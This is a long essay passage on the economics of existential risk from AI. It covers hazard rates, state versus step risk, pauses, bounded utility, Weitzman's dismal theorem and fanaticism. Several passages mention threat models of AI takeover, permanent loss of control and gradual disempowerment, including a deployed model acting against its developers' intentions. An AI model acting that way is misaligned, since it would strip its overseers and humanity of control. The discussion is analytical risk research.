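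The badness of breaking off the human project is not forgone welfare, so the argument that bounded benefits imply a bounded loss does not cover it. It makes extinction worse without increasing what AI can offer, which strengthens the asymmetry. In Jones's model, infinite consumption at γ = 2 justified a risk of up to one in seven, or 14.3 percent. That cutoff would fall to 7.7 percent if breaking off the human project were as bad as all the welfare lost, and to 1.5 percent if it were ten times as bad.

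However, the extra badness would make the loss unbounded only if it were infinite, and neither Adams's view nor a duty to our ancestors implies that it is. Adams does call the search for knowledge "potentially endless". But if the value of the search grows without limit the longer it continues, then the good humanity can still achieve is also unlimited, and the benefits of an AI that helped with the search could be too.

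A person might instead treat the duty as absolute and refuse to trade any risk of extinction for any benefit. This view would not settle whether to build AI, because humanity could die out without it, and the duty would apply to that risk too. Some philosophers feel no such duty. Bostrom cites James Lenman, who argues that it hardly matters when humanity goes extinct, as long as it does not happen too soon.

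## How risk and damage accumulate over time

How long humanity is likely to last depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. If this rate is a constant h, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−ht). At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe is 9.5 percent over a century, 63 percent over 1,000 years and more than 99.99 percent over 10,000 years.

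If the hazard rate changes over time, the hazards of all the periods add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which developers rush from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of permanently losing control of it. That chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, or an average of about 7.7 percent a month. Halving the hazard in every month would lower the chance of catastrophe to 50 percent, not 37.5 percent.

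Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls fast enough to keep the cumulative hazard finite. Suppose the rate is 10 percent in the first century and halves every century after that. The cumulative hazard is then 0.2, and the chance of ever suffering a catastrophe is 18 percent. If the rate instead falls to half its first value in the second century, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth and so on, the cumulative hazard grows without limit. A catastrophe is then certain to happen eventually, though the chance of one would take about 57,000 years to pass 50 percent.

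### Why irreversibility matters more than compounding

Writers who worry about AI often say that its harms compound, and they are partly right, since a risk that looks negligible in any one year becomes a near certainty over enough years. Benefits also compound. If output grows by 2 percent a year and the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year, output in a century will be 7.2 times today's if people survive. The chance of survival is 90.5 percent, so expected output is about 6.6 times today's. Expected output keeps rising as long as the growth rate is higher than the hazard rate.

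The asymmetry exists because some losses are permanent. If a war destroys a fifth of an economy's output, growth of 2 percent a year can restore it in about 11 years, but humanity cannot recover from extinction. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, represents this with a survival term that multiplies the utility of every year. The term is 1 while humanity exists and 0 forever after extinction. Growth can make later years more valuable, but it cannot raise the survival term once it is zero.

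Tristan Harris's claim that AI's harms can cancel its benefits, but not the reverse, is correct in the sense that no benefit can undo extinction. However, some benefits make extinction less likely. For example, a vaccine can stop a pandemic that would otherwise have killed everyone.

### Repeated bets and the Kelly rule

Expected output can keep rising even as extinction becomes almost certain, because the few futures in which people survive are rich enough to keep the average rising. The same problem arises for a gambler who can bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. If he bets everything on heads every round, his expected wealth grows by 20 percent a round. After ten rounds, his expected wealth is 6.2 times what he started with, but there is a 99.4 percent chance that he has nothing.

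In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what share of his money a gambler should bet. If p is the chance of winning and b is the profit per dollar on a winning bet, the share is p − (1 − p)/b, or 20 percent for this coin. The table shows the gambler's wealth after 100 rounds, as a multiple of what he started with.

| Share bet in each round | Average wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
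| 10 percent | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20 percent (Kelly rule) | 50 | 7.5 |
| 40 percent | 2,200 | 0.8 |
| 100 percent | 83 million | 0 |

Over enough rounds, a gambler who follows the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up richer than one who always bets some other share.

The blogger Scott Alexander has applied the rule to technology. He considers technology in general a great bet, and thinks people are far better off trying new inventions, and sometimes getting hurt, than never trying. But a sensible gambler doesn't stake everything even on a great bet, and Alexander thinks anyone who pursues a technology that could destroy the world is staking everything.

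The Kelly rule can't prove that risking everything is always wrong, because it assumes that losing everything is an unbounded loss. Following the rule is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Jones's planner also has logarithmic utility, but Jones gives death a value of zero, and the planner accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction.

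The rule also assumes that the gambler can bet part of his money and keep the rest. AI developers could do something similar by building slightly stronger systems one at a time and stopping if the results look bad. This works if people can survive the early failures. If each of ten steps has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, the total risk is about 18 percent, even if each step looks cautious.

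Refusing a technology may still leave humanity at risk of losing everything, because it may already face a risk of extinction of, say, 0.1 percent a year. Suppose an AI had a one-time extinction risk of 5 percent but would remove all other extinction risks if it worked. People who refused it would have run the same total risk after about 51 years, and more after that. The Kelly rule offers no guidance when every option risks everything.

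### What slowing down does to risk

The 0.1 percent a year is a state risk, which builds up with the time people spend in a dangerous situation. *state vs step risk*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The one-time 5 percent is a step risk, which comes from making a transition and does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. In Bostrom's comparison of AI with surgery, ageing is the state risk and launching superintelligence is the step risk.

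AI itself could pose both state risk and step risk. Gan counts the danger from a model already in use as state risk, because every month of use gives the model another chance to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, is a step risk. Slowing development spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. During a pause, there is no new step risk, but existing models still pose state risk.

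Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers need 18 months to reach some level of ability, the state hazard is 2 percent a month, and the steps add a total hazard of 0.5.

| Policy | Cumulative hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0.86 | 58 percent |
| Half speed | 1.22 | 70 percent |
| One-year pause without safety research | 1.10 | 67 percent |
| One-year pause, then all later hazards are halved | 0.67 | 49 percent |

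A pause is harmful in this example unless people use the time to make later systems safer. It is worthwhile if research done during the pause cuts all later hazards by more than 28 percent. An early pause would do less harm if weaker models are less dangerous, though researchers might learn less from studying them.

The most important unknown is how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. In Gan's scenario, a lab that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the hazard every 2.9 months, so a year's pause spent this way would reduce it about 18-fold. The 2.9-month figure comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured it.

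### The value of surviving one more century

State risk also affects how much there is to lose. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the more dangerous people think the future is, the harder it is for them to claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value.

His simplest model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, assumes that every century humanity survives is worth v and that the risk of extinction in each century is r. People survive the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is:

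V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

If people could remove all of this century's risk but none of the later risk, they would be certain to survive it, and every term in the sum would lose one factor of (1 − r). The future would then be worth v/r, compared with v(1 − r)/r if the risk remained. The difference is exactly v, whatever r is.

| Risk per century | Value of the future | Value if this century were safe | Gain |
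|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 4v | 5v | v |
| 2 percent | 49v | 50v | v |
| 0.1 percent | 999v | 1,000v | v |

A higher risk makes people more likely to lose their future, but it also shortens the future they can expect to lose. These effects cancel exactly, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk starts at 20 percent or 0.1 percent. A cut of one percentage point is worth less when the starting risk is higher. It adds 0.05v if the risk is 20 percent and 0.5v if it is 2 percent, where v is the value of one century.

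Thorstad then makes the model more favourable to his opponents. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half the present century's value when the risk per century is 20 percent, and 50 times its value when the risk is 0.2 percent. Separately, lowering the risk by 90 percent in every century, forever, would be worth 45 times the present century's value if the risk started at 20 percent. That is a lot, but far below Bostrom's figures of 10¹⁶ lives or more.

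### Whether the danger is temporary

A pessimist can avoid this result by arguing that the danger will soon pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", when a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. Thorstad accepts that a time of perils could make extinction astronomically bad, but only if it is brief and the world is very safe afterwards. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century during the time of perils and 0.01 percent afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160v if the danger lasts two centuries, 27v if it lasts ten, and only 0.1v if it lasts fifty, because humanity would be very unlikely to survive that long.

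A temporary danger would also increase the potential benefit of AI. If people faced a 20 percent risk every century without AI, their future would be worth 4v. An AI that permanently lowered the risk to 0.1 percent would raise that to 999v, which would justify a one-time extinction risk of up to 99.6 percent. The argument holds only if the danger comes from something other than AI. If AI causes most of the risk, people could avoid that risk by not building AI.

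Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass. He thinks the arguments that humanity will grow wiser lack detail. For example, if nations learned to act together, each government would care about everyone's survival instead of only its own citizens'. For a country with 5 percent of the world's people, that would make safety at most 20 times as important, but the pessimist needs a change orders of magnitude larger. Settling other planets would not help much either, according to Riley Harris's summary of the paper, because it offers little protection against misaligned AI or engineered diseases.

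Perhaps the most common reason for expecting safety is that advanced AI itself could control the other risks. Thorstad mentions this only in a footnote, where he says it raises too many questions for one paper. A reader of Harris's summary complains that the argument therefore leaves out the main reason people believe in a time of perils. The complaint seems fair, though another reader replies that the idea is "severely unproven".

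Uncertainty about the hazard rate also weakens Thorstad's result. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, points out that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks 0.1 percent a year is at least ten times too high. If 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent are equally likely, humanity's expected future is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, or 5,500 years. A constant rate of about 0.018 percent, much closer to Ng's figure, would give the same expected future. The lower rate dominates the average because most of the expected years come from the case where it is right.

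### Whether growth makes people safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect a time of perils. In their model, better technology makes the world more dangerous unless people do something about it, but it also makes them richer, and richer people are willing to give up more for safety. As in Jones's model, an extra dollar is worth less to them and staying alive is worth more. The hazard rate is:

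hazard = k × A^α × x^β

A is the most that people could consume with the technology they have, x is the share of it they actually consume, and k is a constant. They give up the rest for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning dangerous products. In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If A doubles and x stays the same, the hazard doubles. If people instead keep their total consumption the same, x halves and so does the hazard.

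At first, a planner who weighs consumption against survival gives up no consumption for safety, so the hazard rises. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts giving up some consumption for safety, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution. In their simulation, the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making.

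Faster growth lowers the total risk in this model because people spend fewer years at each dangerous level of technology and become willing to pay for safety sooner. A modest speed-up has a small effect. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

Thorstad criticised an earlier version for treating consumption as the cause of the risk, when most pessimists fear technologies such as AI and engineered viruses. In the current version, technology is the cause. His other main doubt, about whether governments would choose the best policy, still applies.

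Long-term survival in the model also requires a curvature (γ) above 1, the same condition that gives utility a ceiling. The planner gives up consumption until the utility of consuming 1 percent more equals the harm from the added risk. If γ is above 1, the utility of another 1 percent shrinks towards zero as people get richer, so the planner accepts less and less risk. If γ is 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep the cumulative hazard finite. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level, so a catastrophe is eventually certain, and faster growth can bring it closer.

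So in this model, people are careful enough to survive because the benefits of wealth have a ceiling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a γ of 1.5, but most estimates of how the value of a statistical life rises with income imply a γ below 1. Even at 1.5, people give up much of their potential consumption for safety. In the long run, the share they keep halves about every 58 years, while the hazard takes about 170 years to halve.

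Step risk can also reverse the conclusion. If people carry out dangerous experiments twice as fast, they finish a given number in half the time, so doubling the yearly hazard leaves the cumulative hazard unchanged. But if the yearly hazard rises 2.8-fold, perhaps because safety teams cannot keep up, the cumulative hazard rises by about 41 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that in that case there may be a limit to how fast growth should be, but that "as long as there is any state risk at all", the safest growth rate is still above zero (December 2025 draft, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026).

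The argument also concerns technology as a whole, and speeding up AI would not necessarily speed up everything that makes AI safe. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while the danger grows with technology. Humanity may survive forever if technology grows slowly enough, but a catastrophe becomes certain if it grows faster than the safety measures can offset.

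Their main results assume that a planner chooses the best policy, but competition can prevent that. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a certain market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has negative expected value. Governments may behave the same way. A comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, argues that fear of conquest can make countries spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. The Australian Treasury lecture adds that a country pays the full cost of its safety work but gets only part of the benefit, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others.

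2PM, a business newsletter, concludes from the paper that freezing progress while danger exists "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe", which is true of a permanent freeze but not of a pause. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, a ten-year pause in all technology would add about 1 percentage point to the cumulative hazard. If researchers used those ten years to lower AI's one-time risk from 10 percent to 8 percent, the pause would reduce the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their work is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since faster growth reduces risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

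### Damage without a single disaster

All these models treat a catastrophe as one event that either happens or doesn't. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a sudden AI takeover, from "accumulative" ones. In the accumulative case, AI causes many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and economic disruption. None would end civilisation by itself, but together they weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

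Harm can compound because accumulated damage makes other catastrophes more likely. If the annual risk of a catastrophe starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every 20 years, the chance of at least one within a century is 59 percent, compared with 9.5 percent if the annual risk stays constant.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without a final shock and without any AI planning to take control. According to the paper, governments and markets serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over those roles, people lose much of their power to object. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that gets its revenue from AI has less reason to listen to voters.

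Harmful processes can also level off, as when bacteria in a dish run out of food and stop multiplying. Some people expect AI's power to follow a similar S-shaped curve, because computing power is limited and the world is too chaotic for even a brilliant planner to predict. Many AI systems of similar ability might then keep one another in check.

Suppose AI adds 3 units of damage to public institutions every year and people repair a tenth of the accumulated damage. The total levels off at 30, so institutions that collapse at 50 would survive. But if the damage also weakens the courts and newspapers that do the repairing, so that people repair only a twentieth each year, the total rises from 30 towards 60 and passes 50 after about 21 years. The damage is bounded in both cases, but in the second the bound is above the point of collapse.

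One S-shaped curve can also follow another, as transistors followed vacuum tubes, so a slowdown in one technology does not show that progress is near its end. If limits on AI's abilities restrict its harms, they probably restrict its benefits too.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require anything to grow without limit. The loss is bounded because people's influence over their future cannot fall below zero, but if they lost all of that influence, they would have no way to regain it. Having many rival AI systems would not necessarily protect them, because in Kulveit's account competition itself pushes people out.

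## Infinite expected losses and the case for limits on utility

The number of people alive cannot fall below zero, and neither can their influence over the future. But in the standard utility function with curvature γ above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, while it approaches a ceiling as consumption rises. An economist who uses this function has therefore assumed bounded benefits and unbounded harms before considering any facts about AI.

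| Curvature γ | As consumption grows without limit | As consumption falls to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Utility has no ceiling | Utility has a floor |
| Exactly 1 | Utility has no ceiling | Utility has no floor |
| Above 1 | Utility has a ceiling | Utility has no floor |

No single value of γ gives utility both limits.

Jones sets a lower limit on utility by giving death a utility of zero. With γ = 2, his utility function is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's average. It reaches zero at about $5,700 a year. If anyone whose consumption would fall below that level counts as dead, no outcome scores below zero. The formula itself has no lower limit, so this one holds only if nothing is worse than death.

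### How an expected loss becomes infinite

Without a floor, a small chance of extreme poverty can outweigh everything else. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below some level x shrinks in proportion to x^k as x approaches zero. A small k means a heavy tail, in which extreme losses stay fairly likely. The probability density at x is then proportional to x^(k−1), while the utility lost there is proportional to 1/x^(γ−1). The expected loss is the integral of their product, x^(k−γ), down to zero, which is finite only if k is greater than γ − 1. Otherwise, expected utility is minus infinity.

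With γ = 2, the dividing line is k = 1. Utility is 7 − 1/c, so the distance to the ceiling of 7 doubles every time consumption halves. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that consumption stays at today's level and a 10 percent chance that it falls below half, with k = 1. There is then a 5 percent chance that it ends up between a half and a quarter, where the distance is 2 to 4, and a 2.5 percent chance that it ends up between a quarter and an eighth, where the distance is 4 to 8. Each further halving also adds between 0.1 and 0.2 to the expected distance, and there are infinitely many halvings, so the expected distance is infinite. If k is 2 instead, each range is only a quarter as likely as the one before, so the expected distance is finite and expected utility is 5.7, compared with 6 today.

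The infinite expected loss comes from levels of consumption too low for anyone to survive on. In the example with k = 1, expected utility stays above zero, the utility of certain death, until the calculation includes people living on about a billionth of a dollar a year. If everyone below $5,700 counts as dead, expected utility is 5.65.

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) proved a more general result, which he called the "dismal theorem", in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He derives the heavy tail from lack of evidence instead of assuming it. An outcome five standard deviations below the average of a normal, bell-shaped distribution has a chance of about one in 3.5 million if the spread is known exactly. But someone who has to estimate the spread from ten observations should put the chance at about one in a few thousand, because the true spread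 may be larger than those observations suggest.

In Weitzman's model, the logarithm of consumption has a distribution of this kind, so the tail is heavier than any x^k. This effectively sets k to zero in the simple version above, so any γ above 1 makes expected utility minus infinity. Weitzman works with expected marginal utility, the average value of one more guaranteed unit of future consumption, which becomes infinite for the same reason. More observations make extreme outcomes less likely, but no finite number of them makes these expectations finite.

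Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other catastrophes to which the theorem might apply. He considered climate change more worrying than the rest, though he admitted that this might be "little more than raw intuition". He judged each risk by how far existing knowledge limits the tail. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth, for example, so they can be fairly sure that the chance of a collision is small. By the same test, advanced AI looks worse than asteroids, since nobody has observed what happens after people build a superintelligence.

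### Replies to the dismal theorem

William Nordhaus, whose economic models of climate change Weitzman was criticising, answered within months. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he accepts that the choice of probability distribution matters but finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he uses an example to show how strangely the utility function behaves near zero consumption. If an asteroid might reduce consumption to nothing and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion, a utility function with γ above 1 implies that people should pay even if the chance of a collision is one in 10^1,000,000. He suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, just as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death.

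Nordhaus also observes that the theorem does not compare policies. If nothing people do could stop the worst asteroids, those asteroids should not affect any decision, however bad they are. This objection holds when a loss is equally likely under every option, but building a superintelligence changes the chance of the loss.

Pindyck (2010) caps marginal utility in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*. The cap also gives utility a floor, because nobody can lose more than all of their consumption. He compares a heavy-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution for global warming, both of which give roughly a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. In his model, warming of T degrees divides consumption by 1 + T, which is far more damage than most climate models predict. The table uses his formulas with γ = 2 to show the average value of an extra unit of future consumption, relative to a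 value of 1 without warming.

| Warming at which marginal utility stops rising | Consumption left at that point | Average worth, heavy tail | Average worth, thin tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 17 percent | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| 10°C | 9 percent | 12.8 | 12.6 |
| 15°C | 6 percent | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Never | None | Infinite | 13.0 |

With a cap at 5°C, the thin-tailed distribution gives the stronger reason to prevent warming, because it puts more probability on moderate damage. Pindyck concludes that whether a tail is heavy or thin does not by itself determine how much to spend on prevention. If a catastrophe is likely enough and bad enough, people should act to prevent it whatever the distribution's shape.

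Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, agrees that nobody would pay an infinite amount and that a limit on utility removes the infinity. He replies that the result then depends on where economists put the limit, and that they know very little about where it should be. His original paper already contains a floor of this kind. He uses a number λ for how bad the catastrophe is compared with giving up consumption. With γ = 2, utility is λ + 1 − 1/c, which is Jones's function if λ is 6. The share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of catastrophe is λq/(1 + λq).

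| How bad the catastrophe is (λ) | Consumption at which utility reaches zero, as a share of today's | Worth paying to remove a 0.5 percent chance | Worth paying to remove a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 percent | 2.9 percent of consumption | 0.0006 percent |
| 100 | 1 percent | 33 percent | 0.01 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.1 percent | 83 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 1 million | 0.0001 percent | 99.98 percent | 50 percent |

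The table supports Weitzman. A floor makes every answer finite, but moving the floor changes the answer from 3 percent of consumption to nearly all of it. Part of the difference between the first two rows comes from units, because Jones compares a year of life with a year's consumption, whereas Weitzman's figure of 100 compares a whole life with a year's consumption. The larger values reflect a real disagreement about how much worse the end of civilisation would be than the deaths of everyone alive at the time, which economists cannot settle with more data on wages in dangerous jobs.

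Weitzman thinks economists should still compare costs and benefits, but should try many assumptions about the extremes and tell policymakers when the answer depends on which one they choose. That is good advice for Jones's model too, where the acceptable risk depends heavily on γ.

### A utility function with both limits

In *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, Arrow and Priebsch (2014) propose several utility functions with both a ceiling and a floor. They do this by letting curvature rise with consumption, as Kenneth Arrow had suggested in 1965. Curvature must be low near zero consumption for utility to have a floor, and above 1 at high consumption for it to have a ceiling.

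A simple function of this kind is:

u(c) = 7.2 × c/(c + 0.2)

In this function, utility is zero when consumption is zero and never exceeds 7.2. Like Jones's function, it gives the average American a utility of 6 and makes a year of her life worth six years of consumption, so both functions fit the evidence on the value of a statistical life in the United States today equally well. Its curvature is near 0 for the destitute, 1.67 at today's US average and close to 2 for the very rich.

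This function is more plausible than Jones's for the very poor, since it gives someone living on $5,700 a year a utility of 3 instead of zero. But the floor makes little difference to the choice about AI, where the average American's caution comes almost entirely from the ceiling on utility. If AI offered infinite consumption, she should accept a risk of extinction of up to 1.2/7.2, or 17 percent, under this function, compared with 14 percent under Jones's.

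### What past catastrophes show

Whether real tails are heavy enough for the dismal theorem to apply is partly an empirical question. Nordhaus collected data on output per person for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and examined every ten-year period. Output fell by at least 15 percent in about 11 percent of these periods, and by more than half in about 1 percent. War and swings in commodity prices caused many of the largest falls. Of the 25 largest natural disasters he lists, only one, in Iran, coincided with one of the worst economic collapses, and revolution was the more likely cause of that collapse.

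Nordhaus estimates a k of 4.2 for all the large declines. Expected utility would then be minus infinity only if γ were at least 5.2, well above the usual estimates. He concludes that nobody has yet found a tail heavy enough for the theorem to apply.

His data support that conclusion less well for declines of more than 70 percent, where the estimate of k is only 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75. Two standard errors below that estimate, k is under 0.9, and a γ of 2 would be enough to make the expected loss infinite. Nordhaus adds that the true error is larger, because his ten-year periods overlap, and that the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. A country in collapse can also trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them, but no outside help would be available if the whole world collapsed.

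Deaths from wars and epidemics have heavier tails than output. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb studied two thousand years of wars in a 2016 paper and epidemics since antiquity in a 2020 paper. In both cases they found tails so heavy that the average number of deaths per event would be infinite if the pattern held for events of any size. No war or disease can kill more people than exist, so they stretched the scale to make the whole population correspond to infinity, fitted the heavy-tailed distribution on that scale, and converted the result back into deaths. The resulting average is finite but much larger than the average in the historical record.

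For example, suppose every epidemic on record killed at least 1,000 people, and the chance of a death toll above d is the square root of 1,000/d. Half of all epidemics would kill fewer than 4,000 people, but if there were no limit on deaths, the average would be infinite. If deaths are limited to a world population of 8 billion, Cirillo and Taleb's correction gives an average of about 5 million. A historian with records of 100 such epidemics would typically calculate an average of about 350,000, because the epidemics that account for most of the true average are too rare to appear in most samples of that size.

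When losses are counted in lives, then, a heavy tail makes the expected loss larger than experience suggests, but not infinite, and the worst cases account for much of it. People who judge the danger from AI by the accidents so far could make the same mistake as the historian, though we cannot learn from records of wars and epidemics how heavy the tail for AI is.

### Gambles that nobody should value at infinity

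The case for limits on utility is much older than the dispute about climate change. In the St Petersburg gamble, a casino tosses a coin until it lands tails. It pays 1 ducat if that happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds half a ducat to the average payment, so the average is infinite. Gabriel Cramer, a Swiss mathematician, wrote in 1728 that no reasonable man would pay 20 ducats to play.

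Cramer considered treating any sum above 2²⁴ ducats, about 17 million, as no better than 2²⁴, which makes the gamble worth 13 ducats. Ten years later, Daniel Bernoulli suggested that people value the logarithm of money. The gamble is then worth 2 ducats to someone who owns nothing else. But a logarithm has no upper limit, so larger prizes can make the expected utility infinite again. This happens if the prizes are 10², 10⁴, 10⁸ ducats and so on, because the logarithm doubles each time the probability halves. The mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that for every unbounded utility function, some gamble has infinite expected utility.

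The gamble matters, even though no casino could pay such prizes, because the case for maximising expected utility rests on axioms about rational choice, and infinite values violate them. One of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms implies that if Z is better than Y, adding a small enough chance of something else to Y does not make it better than Z. Let Z be a long and happy life, Y an early death and X a gamble with infinite expected utility. As Arrow and Priebsch point out, adding any chance of X to Y, however small, then makes it better than Z. A one-in-a-trillion chance of playing the gamble, with early death otherwise, would be better than the long and happy life.

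Leonard Savage's axioms rule out unbounded utility, though he seems not to have noticed when he first published them in 1954. He called bounded utility reasonable but mathematically awkward, then corrected himself in a footnote to the second edition. One of his axioms holds that an option is at least as good as another if it is better than every outcome the other could produce. Suppose a woman owns a St Petersburg ticket, with prizes in units of utility. Whatever it pays will be finite, so she would give up one unit of utility to exchange that prize for a second ticket. By Savage's axiom, she should therefore be willing to pay one unit to swap the tickets before either game begins, even though they are identical.

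Arrow's axioms have the same consequence. They require a person who prefers one option to another to keep that preference when the outcome changes in some sufficiently unlikely event. When utility has no limit, the new outcome can always be extreme enough to reverse that preference.

The philosopher Vann McGee gives a further argument, which the forum post *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* summarises. He constructs an endless series of bets that each look favourable to someone with unbounded utility but together guarantee a loss. Here is a version with a coin that someone tosses until it lands tails:

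| Bet | Loses if the first tails comes on | Wins if the first tails comes on | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | toss 1: 1 unit | toss 2: 3 units | 1/4 |
| 2 | toss 2: 4 units | toss 3: 9 units | 1/8 |
| 3 | toss 3: 10 units | toss 4: 21 units | 1/16 |

The series continues in the same way. Someone who accepts every bet loses exactly one unit no matter when the coin lands tails. If that happens on the third toss, for example, she wins 9 on the second bet and loses 10 on the third. The stakes grow without limit, so nobody could offer the whole series to a person whose utility has both a ceiling and a floor.

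McGee concedes that no mortal can place infinitely many bets. A commenter on the post compares the argument to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which has different totals depending on how one groups the terms. Mathematicians accept that some series have no sum, rather than concluding that there is a largest number. By analogy, one could keep unbounded utility and accept that some collections of bets have no defined value. This is a fair reply, but anyone who makes it has to explain how to choose when offered such a collection.

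If resources are finite, a floor on utility matters more than a ceiling. Arrow showed in 1974 that expected utility is finite for every gamble with a finite average payoff, as long as utility has a floor and each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before. No ceiling is needed, because average utility then cannot grow faster than average consumption. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, notes that the standard utility function meets Arrow's conditions only when γ is below 1. When γ is above 1, the function has a ceiling but no floor, so expected losses can be infinite even if resources are finite.

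### Fanaticism and timidity

Limits on utility also have drawbacks. In a 2021 paper, *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine someone on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9 percent. She accepts. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9 percent of that probability, and keeps offering trades that each multiply the prize by ten and reduce her chance of getting it by only a thousandth of its current value.

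After 1,000 trades, her ticket works with a probability of 37 percent. After 50,000, it promises 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is about 2 in 10²², so she will almost certainly die that night. There are three ways to respond:

- She can approve of every trade and of the final ticket. This is fanaticism, which means letting a tiny probability of an enormous outcome override any certain, moderate one.
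- She can refuse at some point, and so turn down a prize ten times as large to avoid a tiny added risk. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity.
- She can hold that each ticket is better than the one before it but that the last is not better than the first. Her preferences are then intransitive.

They prove that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of these features. Bounded utility is timid. In Jones's model with γ = 2, someone with a thousand times today's consumption has a utility of 6.999 out of a maximum of 7, so she would refuse a one in 5,000 risk of death even in return for infinite consumption.

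A floor on utility has the reverse of a ceiling's drawback. A planner close to the floor would accept a disaster ten times as bad to make it slightly less likely. This seems wrong when the disaster is measured in deaths, but less troubling when it affects only one person's consumption, since starving on a dollar a year is hardly worse than starving on ten.

Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. If the total value of the world has an upper limit, the worth of a gamble depends on how close the total already is to that limit. A charity deciding whether to fund a long shot would therefore need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt. He also argues that someone who rejects fanaticism will sometimes prefer one option while knowing that any further evidence would make her prefer the other.

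The Egyptian example is a good objection to a ceiling on the value of the whole world, but not to a limit on how well off one person can be, because the happiness of ancient Egyptians does not affect how much that person would gain from a better life. Total utility can also be very large even if each person's utility is limited. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, prove that expected total utility is a coherent goal if each person's utility has a ceiling and a floor and the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. A social planner could still be fanatical about the number of people in the future, but not about how rich or poor each of them is.

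In the comments on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a reader asks how anyone would set the limits. Limits low enough to affect ordinary decisions look like indifference to large numbers of people, while much higher ones make no practical difference. Another commenter suggests keeping utility unbounded for certain outcomes and ignoring very small probabilities instead. That avoids fanaticism, but someone then has to choose the cutoff, and one large risk can usually be divided into many that are small enough to ignore.

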